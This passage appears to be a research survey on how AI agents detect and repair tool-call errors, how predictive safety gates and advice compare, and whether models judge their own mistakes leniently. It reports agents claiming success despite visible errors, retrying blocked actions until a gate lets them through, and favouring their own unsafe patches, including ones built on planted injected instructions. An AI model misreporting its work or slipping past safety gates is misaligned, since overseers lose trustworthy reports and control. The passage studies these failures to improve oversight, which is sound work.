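On ALFWorld, memory provides some of the same information as the rules. WorldEvolver, an earlier system that also learns from mismatches but has no such procedure for validating rules, solved 72.4% of the tasks with memory and GPT-5.4. *EvoBelief* solved only six more of the 134 tasks in the same setting.

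The rules helped more when the environment changed without warning. In a grid world, a different key began to open the door after 20 of 40 episodes. On one set of tasks there, *EvoBelief* solved 62% of episodes before the change and 95% after it, while the version without rules solved none. The developers had used these settings while building the system, but the gap was similar on new ones, at 70% against 1%. *EvoBelief* also completed 10 of 12 standard tasks that required it to discover a numerical law from its own measurements, and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the other systems completed none.

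In the grid world, removing the experiments reduced success about as much as removing the learned rules, because the important hypotheses never gained enough support without experiments. Success also fell when the system ran the experiments and validated the rules but could not carry out plans based on them. After noticing a mismatch, the system therefore needed further evidence before it could use what it had noticed. The shop could look for such evidence in its records of past refunds.

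### Errors with and without an error message

Most agents have no separate mechanism for comparing results with predictions and just read what the tool returns. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often they notice a fault. Kraishan ran six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, and introduced one fault in four-fifths of the sessions. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth produced a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A judge model then read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

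| Fault | Sessions | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |

Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of sessions where the tool returned a wrong value, 32.5 points less often than when the fault came with an error message. The 58.8% probably overstates how many wrong values they noticed, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of sessions where the call had worked. If they raised unrelated complaints just as often in the sessions with wrong values, they noticed about 44% of those values.

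Some wrong values are also easier to notice than others. A fuel level above the tank's capacity contradicts a known fact, but a share price that is 20% too high may contradict nothing the agent has seen.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Tools Fail* that models trust faulty tools too much. They gave five models arithmetic problems and answers from a broken calculator, and the models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were much better at rejecting answers with the wrong sign. Sun and colleagues note that people catch such errors because they roughly know what result to expect. For example, someone who multiplies 120 by 131 expects a number around 10,000 that ends in zero.

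Warning models that the calculator could be wrong helped some of them a lot. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned in writing, while GPT-4's rose only from 86% to 89%. Kraishan tried a similar remedy with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, telling them to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of wrong values hardly changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. He suggests that a general instruction has less effect when the agent is partway through a longer plan. Agents also often have no second source to check a value against, whereas a model can recalculate a sum. The instruction didn't require the agents to write down what they expected before each call, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing that would help.

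Extra reasoning didn't help agents notice faults either. Models that reasoned at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 points less often than counterparts from the same family, and the difference was clearest in the Qwen pair. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no more likely to recover. However, the judge counted only what agents wrote, so a model that noticed a fault without mentioning it would count as having missed it.

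### Finding an error and repairing it

An agent that notices an error still has to fix it. Kraishan counted a session as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Agents recovered in 55.6% of sessions when they had noticed the fault and 55.7% when they hadn't, but these figures combine different types of fault. Within each type, noticing went with better recovery, though this partly reflects which models notice more. The measure also doesn't capture errors that affect only what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it can count as recovered because the environment is unchanged.

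Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, separated detection from repair more directly. They studied ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. Three judge models read each session and located the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the session up to that point and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it.

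The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of cases, although their instructions didn't tell them to. These checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of those errors. The table shows four of the ten agents.

| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
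| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 57% |

The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their wrong solutions but repaired more of the errors they found. They may make fewer obvious mistakes, which would leave mostly errors that are hard to detect.

When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. This precision is high partly because the first solution was often wrong. When the checks found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. An agent's tests can miss an error if, for example, they contain the same misunderstanding as the solution.

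These detection rates cover only the first round of checks, and agents later fixed some errors that this round had missed. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose 29 points from its first solutions to its final ones, but by a rough calculation, only about 19 of those points came from fixing errors found in the first round.

A successful repair often starts with an error message. In one session, GLM-5.2 had to complete a mathematical proof that a computer could verify. When its first version failed, the proof checker's error message identified the line and the two expressions that didn't match. The agent realized it had applied an equation in the wrong direction, corrected the step and ran the checker again. With the refund of 12000, the agent would get no such indication of a mistake.

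Luo and colleagues also trained smaller models to check and repair their own work. A small model produced a solution, then GLM-5.2 took over to check it and fix any errors. The small model learned only from GLM-5.2's part of the session. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 26.6% to 36.3%, compared with 27.7% when it learned from complete sessions by GLM-5.2. Practice on its own kinds of mistakes probably accounts for some of the difference. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 33.3% when training sessions started from the small model's solutions and 29.2% when they started from GLM-5.2's.

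### Why a failed call can come back

Even an explicit error message may not stop an agent from making the same call again. Agent software usually adds the failed call and its error message to the history, on the assumption that the model will then avoid that call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

He used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. At each decision point, he compared the probabilities of four calls: the one that had failed, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. If the model had always written its most probable token, it would have produced an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

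To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral response that said nothing about success or failure. If $C$ is the history before the failed call $a$, the change in the call's log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{error}})}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{presence of the call}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{error}})}{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})}}_{\text{effect of the error message}}.$$

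The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the increase. Gumaan attributes this to copying. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier passage that matches the most recent tokens and make the tokens that followed it more likely. So once a model starts to write a refund call, it can copy the rest from the failed call in its history, including the wrong amount. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by much less. Gumaan measured only output probabilities, so the role of induction heads is an inference.

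If copying is the problem, removing the call's text should help. Gumaan replaced the failed call with a short description of what went wrong. For a failed refund of 45000, the history might include a note that the amount exceeded the remaining charge, but not the call itself. These descriptions removed 76% of the increase in log-probability. Noting only that the attempt had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from the explanation.

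Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself. The second column shows how many of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action.

| Treatment of a failed call | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
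| Keep the call but block the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Replace the call and block it | 7% | 33% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt was the worst option because it restored the history that had led to the mistake. The model always wrote its most probable token, so it usually made the same mistake again. With random sampling, deletion would probably cause fewer repeats.

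Replacing or blocking the call reduced repetition but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. In 18% of its actions the model wrote ordinary prose where it needed a call, which neither remedy addresses. Instructing the model not to repeat calls raised task success, but the effect on repetition was within the margin of error, and Gumaan couldn't explain the improvement.

Larger models may be less prone to this problem. The failed call's share rose to 0.88 in the smallest model but only to 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B. In Kraishan's study, which used more capable models, agents made three or more identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of the sessions with a fault.

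### Reporting success too early

An agent can also stop too soon and report success. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) measured this in *Done Is Not Correct*, using computer-aided design tasks in which an agent writes code that defines a mechanical part. Software can measure the finished part exactly, so they could check each claim of success against the specification. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max on 13 parts, with 156 attempts under each set of rules.

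When the agents wrote the code in one go, without measuring the part, they reported success in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 attempts (14.1%), the agent reported success but the software produced a valid part that failed at least one requirement. The researchers then let the agents revise their code and see measurements of each version. They accepted a claim of success only after the agent had seen measurements of its final version. The measurements didn't include the target values or a pass/fail result. These failures fell to 5 (3.2%), and the share of success claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%.

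Most of this improvement seems to come from the rule about when an agent could claim success. When agents received the same measurements but could claim success for a version they had not yet measured, there were 14 silent failures and only 68% of the claims were correct. The difference in silent failures is borderline statistically significant, and the researchers ran some of these comparisons three months apart. The difference in claim accuracy is much clearer.

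One part, an L-shaped bracket, had an ambiguous specification and accounted for many of the failures. Excluding the bracket, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 in 144 attempts.

The rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on what it sees. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing, a hollow cylindrical part, with a hole 15 mm deep instead of the specified 30 mm. The measurements showed the error, and the agent mentioned in its final message that the hole was half the required depth. It still reported that the part was done, with a stated confidence of 60%.

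The shop could similarly require the agent to read the refund record before telling the customer that the refund is complete. But the agent might read "€120" and still report success, as in the bushing example. If the order system already lists €45 as the amount owed, ordinary software can compare the two numbers and alert a person if they differ, without relying on the agent's judgement.

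## Do agents act on the predictions they are given?

An accurate prediction prevents a wrong tool call only if it changes what the agent, or the software around it, does. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would use a simulator when given one. At each turn, the model could act in the real environment or try the action in the simulator first.

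The nine models tested take both images and text and come from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find an object in a 3D building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Some mistakes are irreversible, since a fall ends the episode and a box pushed into a corner stays there. The simulator copied the environment and its rules, so poor predictions can't explain poor results.

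The models also answered questions about spatial relations in pictures, and could use a video-generation model as the simulator. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1% of these questions, and GPT-5 never did. Encouraging simulation in the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4o or GPT-5. In the tasks with actions, use ranged from 7% of episodes to nearly all. The table shows five of the models on those tasks.

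| Model | Episodes with a simulation, when optional | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the optional simulator than without it, and all nine did worse when the prompt told them to simulate every action first. The forced-use scores probably overstate the harm, because each simulation used up one of the 15 turns in an episode. Under forced use, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12 simulations in 14 turns, which left it about two turns to do the task. But the turn limit probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since GPT-5 averaged only four simulations in 11 turns and still lost nine points.

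Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. To find out why, they had GPT-4o compare sessions with and without the simulator and label the cause of each difference. Its main label matched human judgement in 82% of the 60 cases they checked. In the tasks with actions, agents often repeated the same moves or kept replanning without making progress. On the picture questions, they tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured, and a vague request could produce a plausible picture that supported a wrong guess.

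Qian and colleagues conclude that agents lack what they call foresight governance, the ability to decide what to simulate, what the result means and when to act on it. They suggest that agents simulate several competing options instead of one. After fine-tuning on 531 successful sessions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator more and its success rate on the frozen lake rose from 45% to 48%, but it did no better on a set of picture questions absent from the training data.

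GPT-5 improved on the frozen lake task, from 77% to 89% with the optional simulator and 91% with forced use. Foresight should help most on tasks like this, where one wrong step is final. But the gain with the optional simulator was eight episodes out of 64, and GPT-5 used the simulator in only 13, so some of that gain may be due to chance.

### Advice or a gate

An agent that ignores predictions, or misreads them, could still be safe if other software acted on them. In their survey, Li and colleagues separate world models that show an agent possible futures from those that screen or rewrite the actions it proposes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared the two approaches under three settings:

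- With no prediction, the agent acts as usual.
- With advice, the agent can ask a predictor about a proposed action, and then keep the action, change it or ask again. It can also skip the question.
- With a gate, software sends each eligible action to the predictor and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent sees the reasons and proposes another action, which the gate checks in turn.

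Unless stated otherwise, the same model was both actor and predictor. The gate follows the design of Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, where the predictor receives a list of safety rules and forecasts both the immediate result of an action and its later effect on the task. A fixed formula turns the rules that the action would break into a risk score $r$, and the action may run only if

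$$r(h_t, a_t) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set in advance.

Zhao and colleagues tested the three settings on digital office tasks from HarnessAudit-Bench, a benchmark that *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) introduced. Each task has rules about which tools the agent may call, which files and records it may touch, and who may receive which information. The safety score starts at 100 and loses points for each kind of breach, so a score of 77 doesn't mean that 77% of tasks were safe. The completion score gives partial credit.

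| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

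Advice lowered the safety score for two models and raised it slightly for the other two. The gate raised it for all four, by between 3 and 10 points. With the gate, completion fell by about 8 points for GLM and 5 for GPT-5.6-Terra, but hardly changed for Gemini. Zhao and colleagues conclude that giving predictions a larger role doesn't reliably improve safety. On these office tasks, that is true of advice but not of the gate.

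Using predictions took much more computing. The average task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate, which is 6.3 times the figure without predictions. *DreamGuard* (2026) likewise identifies the computing needed for each check as a weakness of guardrails that have a language model reason about the future.

The gate did less well on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks with hazards such as water near electricity. Gemini completed 33% of tasks with confirmed safety with the gate, up from 20% without it, though its success rate regardless of safety fell from 96% to 93%. GLM's rate of safe completion fell from 28% to 21%, and the other two models' rates changed by less than two points. The safe completion rate is more useful than the two separate scores for office work because it counts only tasks that the agent both finished and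 did safely.

Scores on the household tasks also varied for reasons other than the predictions. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice on these tasks, yet its share of safe successes was 22.0% in the advice setting and 27.5% without predictions. It received no predictions in either setting, so the drop must come from chance or from the mention of the tool in the prompt. Other differences of a few points may therefore not be effects of the predictions either.

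### A different model as predictor

A model that both writes and checks an action might approve its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept Qwen3.5-27B as the actor in the office tasks and tried two other models as predictors. The table shows the change in score from a matching run without predictions.

| Predictor | Safety with advice | Safety with gate | Completion with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
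| Qwen3.5-27B itself | −3.4 | +8.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | −5.9 | +2.7 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −4.8 | +3.7 | −2.5 |

Advice again lowered safety with every predictor, and the gate again raised it while slightly reducing completion. The gate raised safety most when Qwen checked itself, the opposite of what one would expect if shared blind spots were the main problem. But these are single comparisons, and Qwen's safety score without any predictor varied by two points between runs, so they can't establish which predictor is best.

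### When advice becomes reassurance

In the office tasks, agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of sessions. They then changed their next action about nine times in ten, but this seldom turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Zhao and colleagues measured the rate at 20% for Gemini, 17% for GLM, 13% for Qwen and zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

Recorded sessions suggest that one reason may be that agents take a forecast of no risk as permission to go ahead with an action they have already prepared. One agent had drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing it was irreversible. The predictor found no violation, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case. Two other agents also took a risk score of zero as permission, although in one of these sessions the action was harmless.

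Our refund agent could likewise see a correct forecast that its refund of 12000 will go through and take it as confirmation that €120 is the right amount.

A gate is harder to ignore, but the agent can retry a blocked action. In one household session, the agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor advised switching the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulation had no such switch, and it then proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but the predictor now put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate let the action through. The session failed both the safety check and the task. As with selection among many drafts, each new attempt gives the predictor another chance to make a mistake.

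### Risks that accuracy hides

Zhao and colleagues also tested predictors separately from agents, by running seven models on recorded sessions. Each model received the history and a proposed action, and predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The predictions covered up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household tasks.

Many predictors had fairly high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. Some models with lower accuracy found risks more consistently than models with higher accuracy, so choosing a predictor by accuracy could mean choosing one that misses more risks.

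Zhao and colleagues also measured whether the predictor named the right rule. For every action that either the predictor or the reference labels marked as risky, they checked whether the two lists of broken rules shared at least one rule. This matters for a gate because the agent uses the explanation to revise its action. If the predictor blocks a refund for the wrong reason, the agent may change something that was already right.

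Recall and agreement about the rules often dropped after the first action, even where accuracy held steady. But Qwen-AgentWorld, the model trained to simulate environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly, and some models recovered at later steps in the household tasks. Predicting intermediate steps one by one didn't consistently help.

Forecasting several actions ahead is difficult partly because the model has to predict what the agent will choose to do as well as what will result. If the recorded agent later publishes a document containing personal details, the model must predict the decision to publish. A low score on long-range forecasts therefore doesn't prove that the model misunderstands consequences.

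With a refund, any harm is immediate, so the first prediction matters most, but other actions do harm only later. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets one project running by changing a computer's main Python version, but breaks other software that relied on the old version. A gate that detects only immediate breaches would allow the change.

### Does the content of a prediction matter?

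If a gate makes an agent safer because the predictions are informative, spoiling the predictions should undo the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the office tasks by altering the predictor's text before the agent and the gate received it. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or neutral filler, or garbled its key words. They also tried reversing the whole prediction, so that a risky action appeared safe and a safe one risky. The table gives the safety score followed by the completion score.

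| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal gate | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |

With reversed predictions, all three models got their highest safety scores of the three settings but completed almost nothing. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a gate that blocks whatever looks harmless will block most of the agent's work. An agent that does very little breaks few rules. Gemini, for example, got a perfect safety score and a completion score below 5.

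The unrelated text had a milder effect, raising Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and cutting completion from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's safety score also rose and its completion fell when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled, but Gemini did worse on both scores. Zhao and colleagues see the safety gains that persisted under corrupted predictions as evidence that agents don't use the content faithfully.

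That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Removing, replacing or garbling the explanation left the predictor's original verdict in place, so the gate still blocked the actions flagged as risky. The verdict is part of the prediction, and probably the part that matters most for safety. The experiment shows that the gate can keep an agent safe without a useful explanation. The drop in task completion suggests that Qwen did use the explanation to find an acceptable way of finishing the task after a block.

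Reversal changed the verdict, but it also changed how many actions the gate stopped. A fairer test would block the same number of actions at random. If that improved safety just as much, the benefit would come from the agent taking fewer actions rather than from predicting which ones are dangerous.

### What end results leave out

Many studies of predictive safeguards report only how safe and successful agents are with the complete system. The reversed predictions show why a high safety score alone is not evidence of good predictions. Even when safety and success both improve, something other than the prediction may be the cause.

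The results in *SafePred* illustrate this. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the actor and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. On WASP, a benchmark in which web pages contain hostile instructions aimed at the agent, the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 51% to 96%. Doing less can't explain this gain, because only completed tasks count. But the system also gave the agent rules, feedback and a revised plan. Showing the agent the rules alone raised compliance from 55% to 89%, but didn't raise the rate of task success. The full system reached 98% compliance.

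Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. They tested each version on 44 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop work, choosing tasks where the harm would come later. Their table compares these versions with the full system's 35% success rate, but that rate is for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Their other figures imply that the full system succeeded on 11 of these 44, or 25%. Without long-term prediction, the agent succeeded on 10, and compliance fell from 44 tasks to 41. Differences this small are weak evidence about whether long-term prediction helps.

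In the same experiment, when Chen and colleagues removed the step-by-step advice on risks, the agent still complied with the rules on all 44 tasks but succeeded on only seven. With no predictor and only a general instruction to be safe, it again complied on every task but succeeded on only one.

Some recent research on feedback for programming models uses placebos to separate these effects. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studied two Qwen models that write software tests and receive feedback on which planted bugs the tests catch. Compared with no feedback, a placebo without the specific details lowered the share of bugs caught by 6.2 points for one model and raised it by 3.2 points for the other. With real feedback, the share was only 0.1 points higher than with the placebo for the first model and 0.5 points lower for the second. As in the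 experiment with altered predictions, the placebo kept some information, in this case a rough signal of progress, so comparing it with real feedback tests only the value of the details.

The benefit of an extra attempt can also be mistaken for a benefit of feedback. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small models tried to repair programs that had failed. They succeeded in as many cases overall when shown the program and facts about how it failed as when they started afresh with the same budget. A gate also gives an agent extra attempts, since every block leads to a new proposal, so comparing a gated agent with one that acts once cannot show how much the prediction itself contributed.

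### Where blocking helped

The gate worked best when it used real outcomes instead of predicted ones. Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment in which the proposed action runs. Software checked the outcome against the available safety rules before the gate let the action run in the real environment. In the office tasks, Gemini's safety score was 82.4 with the sandbox, 72.2 with the normal gate and 69.5 without predictions. Its completion score was also highest with the sandbox, at 89.7.

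The other two models, Qwen and GLM, had about the same safety scores with the sandbox as with the normal gate, and Qwen's completion fell by four points. Better information about each action was evidently not enough to improve their safety. The sandbox also examines one action at a time and applies only the checks available, so a session can still break a rule that those checks don't cover.

The office tasks may suit a gate better than the household tasks because their rules concern specific tools, files and recipients, which a predictor can compare with the proposed call. The shop would also benefit from specific rules. If a refund must equal the price of the items reported broken, the predictor has a reason to reject 12000, which a general instruction to avoid financial harm may not provide. The shop could limit the gate to calls that move money, which would avoid most of the extra token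 use. It would then need to count correct refunds as well as prevented ones, because a gate that stopped every refund would block the lamp customer's correct €45 refund along with the mistaken €120 one.

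## Does a model overlook its own mistakes?

The easiest predictor to use for a gate is the model that wrote the call. Earlier results suggested that such a model may approve its own mistakes, but few studies compared how it judges its own mistakes with how it judges another model's. A model may miss its own mistake because it still works from the assumption that caused it, because it is more lenient towards actions that look like its own, or because it bases its tests on the same assumption. All of this can happen whenever the same weights write and check the call, even without joint training.

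### One false assumption, two jobs

Suppose our refund agent assumes that the payment system takes amounts in euros, when it actually takes cents. To refund €45, the agent enters 45, which the system processes as 45 cents. The software then prompts the same model to predict the result. The model still assumes euros, so it predicts that the customer will get €45. That matches what the shop owes, so the check lets the call through. The real response doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it contains the amount 45 and the status "succeeded", and the model interprets that as €45 too.

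The same thing happens when the model is wrong about the facts of the case rather than about how the tool behaves. If the model has misread the complaint and assumes that all three items arrived broken, it will write 12000 and then judge €120 to be the right amount. The overlap that can help a model predict its own next call also makes it harder for the model to notice these mistakes.

A model will probably catch a random slip on a second look. If it nearly always writes 4500 but occasionally samples 45000, its weights still give 4500 a higher probability. Shared weights are a problem mainly for mistakes that the model would make again.

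The invented example of 1,000 calls, 100 of them wrong, can illustrate the harm this could do. Suppose a check catches 80% of other models' mistakes when the shop tests it, but only 50% of the model's own. Both percentages are also invented.

| Invented example | Recall of 80% | Recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls stopped | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong calls let through | 20 | 50 |
| Correct calls stopped | 45 | 45 |
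| Precision | 64% | 53% |
| Share of executed calls that are wrong | 2.3% | 5.5% |

The shop would expect 20 wrong calls to get through and would get 50. It wouldn't take many shared assumptions to produce this gap. Let $s$ be the share of wrong calls that rest on an assumption the predictor shares, and suppose it misses all of those but catches a share $r$ of the others. Then

$$\text{recall} = (1 - s)\,r.$$

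With $r = 0.8$, recall falls to 50% when $s$ is 37.5%.

### Why asking again helps little

The shop might try to fix this by asking the model for several risk estimates and averaging them. How much that helps depends on whether the estimates err in the same direction. Write the error of estimate $i$ as $e_i = b + \xi_i$, where $b$ is the part common to all estimates of one call and $\xi_i$ is random and independent. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average of $k$ errors is

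$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr].$$

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) applies this formula to groups of agents built on the same model. The table gives the variance as a share of a single estimate's variance.

| Estimates averaged | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
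| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Averaging several estimates removes only the part of the error that is independent between them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging any number of estimates reduces the error less than averaging two independent ones would. If the software sends the same prompt each time and always takes the most probable token, the correlation is essentially 1, so repeating the estimate doesn't reduce the error.

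The correlation for checks on tool calls is unknown, but there is some related evidence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the findings of repeated reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%. A second review therefore turns up new points, but the overlap doesn't show how many are real errors. The paper also cites a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so using a different model doesn't guarantee independent errors.

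### Wrong answers with the author hidden

To show that a model overlooks its own mistakes more than other models' mistakes, an experiment must test it on both. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images rather than tool calls. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from six small open models on five sets of questions. Each model then judged every wrong answer in a new conversation, without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgements.

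Some models accept almost anything, and some models' errors are harder to spot. The researchers used a regression to separate both effects from the extra acceptance when a model judged its own error. The second column of the table gives this extra acceptance as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. A ratio of 1 would mean that it made no difference whether the error was the model's own or another model's.

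| Model | Odds ratio, own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models. If a model accepts half of the other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means it accepts 90%.

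The last two columns come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. In this sample, the models also favoured their own correct answers, so part of the effect is a general preference for their own output. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers, with a 95% interval of 2 to 12 points. The difference varied a lot between models. Gemma accounts for much of the average, and Phi-4's preference was stronger for correct answers.

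Jin and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for a familiar style, which a model might respond to even when the author's name is hidden.

A further experiment suggests shared blind spots. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same model answer each question again without seeing its earlier answer. It was right only 8% of the time, gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it 76% of the time, and made different or unclear errors in the remaining cases. The model can't have repeated its errors out of deference to its earlier answer, because that answer wasn't in the prompt.

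When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers, their average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% after five rounds.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to tool calls. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average, but the five models in one comparison accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. A tool call that issues a refund also depends on text and numbers rather than on fine details of a scan.

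### Leniency from authorship

A model might also judge an action more mildly simply because it appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and compared three arrangements:

- In a fresh conversation, the user presents the action and asks for a rating.
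- In the same turn, the model writes the action and rates it in a single response.
- In the next turn, the action appears as the model's previous message and the user then asks for a rating.

The same model rates the same action in every arrangement, so if it were bad at recognizing a type of mistake, that would affect all of its ratings. Any difference between the ratings must come from the conversation.

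In one test, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. When the models gave the ratings in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when they rated a patch in the turn after writing it and to 0.89 when they did so in the same turn, mainly because they rated their failing patches too highly. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

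Another test used code with security flaws. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write unsafe code, such as code open to database attacks, in a project's comments, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

When Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document in a simulated office, it sometimes gave 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when it appeared to have sent the document itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

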